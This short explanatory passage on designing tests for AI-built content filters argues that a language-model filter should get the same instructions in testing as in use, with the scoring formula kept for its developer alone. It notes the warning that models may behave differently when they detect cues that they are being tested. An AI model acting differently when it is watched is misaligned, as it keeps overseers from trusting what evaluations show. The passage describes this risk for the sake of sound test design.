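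An agent whose task is to build the best filter needs to see the scoring formula, for the same reasons a human developer does. But if the filter is itself a language model, a formula in its prompt is a cue that it is being tested, and the International Network warns that models may behave differently when they detect such cues. The filter should therefore get the same instructions in the test as in use, including how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm, and only its developer should get the formula.
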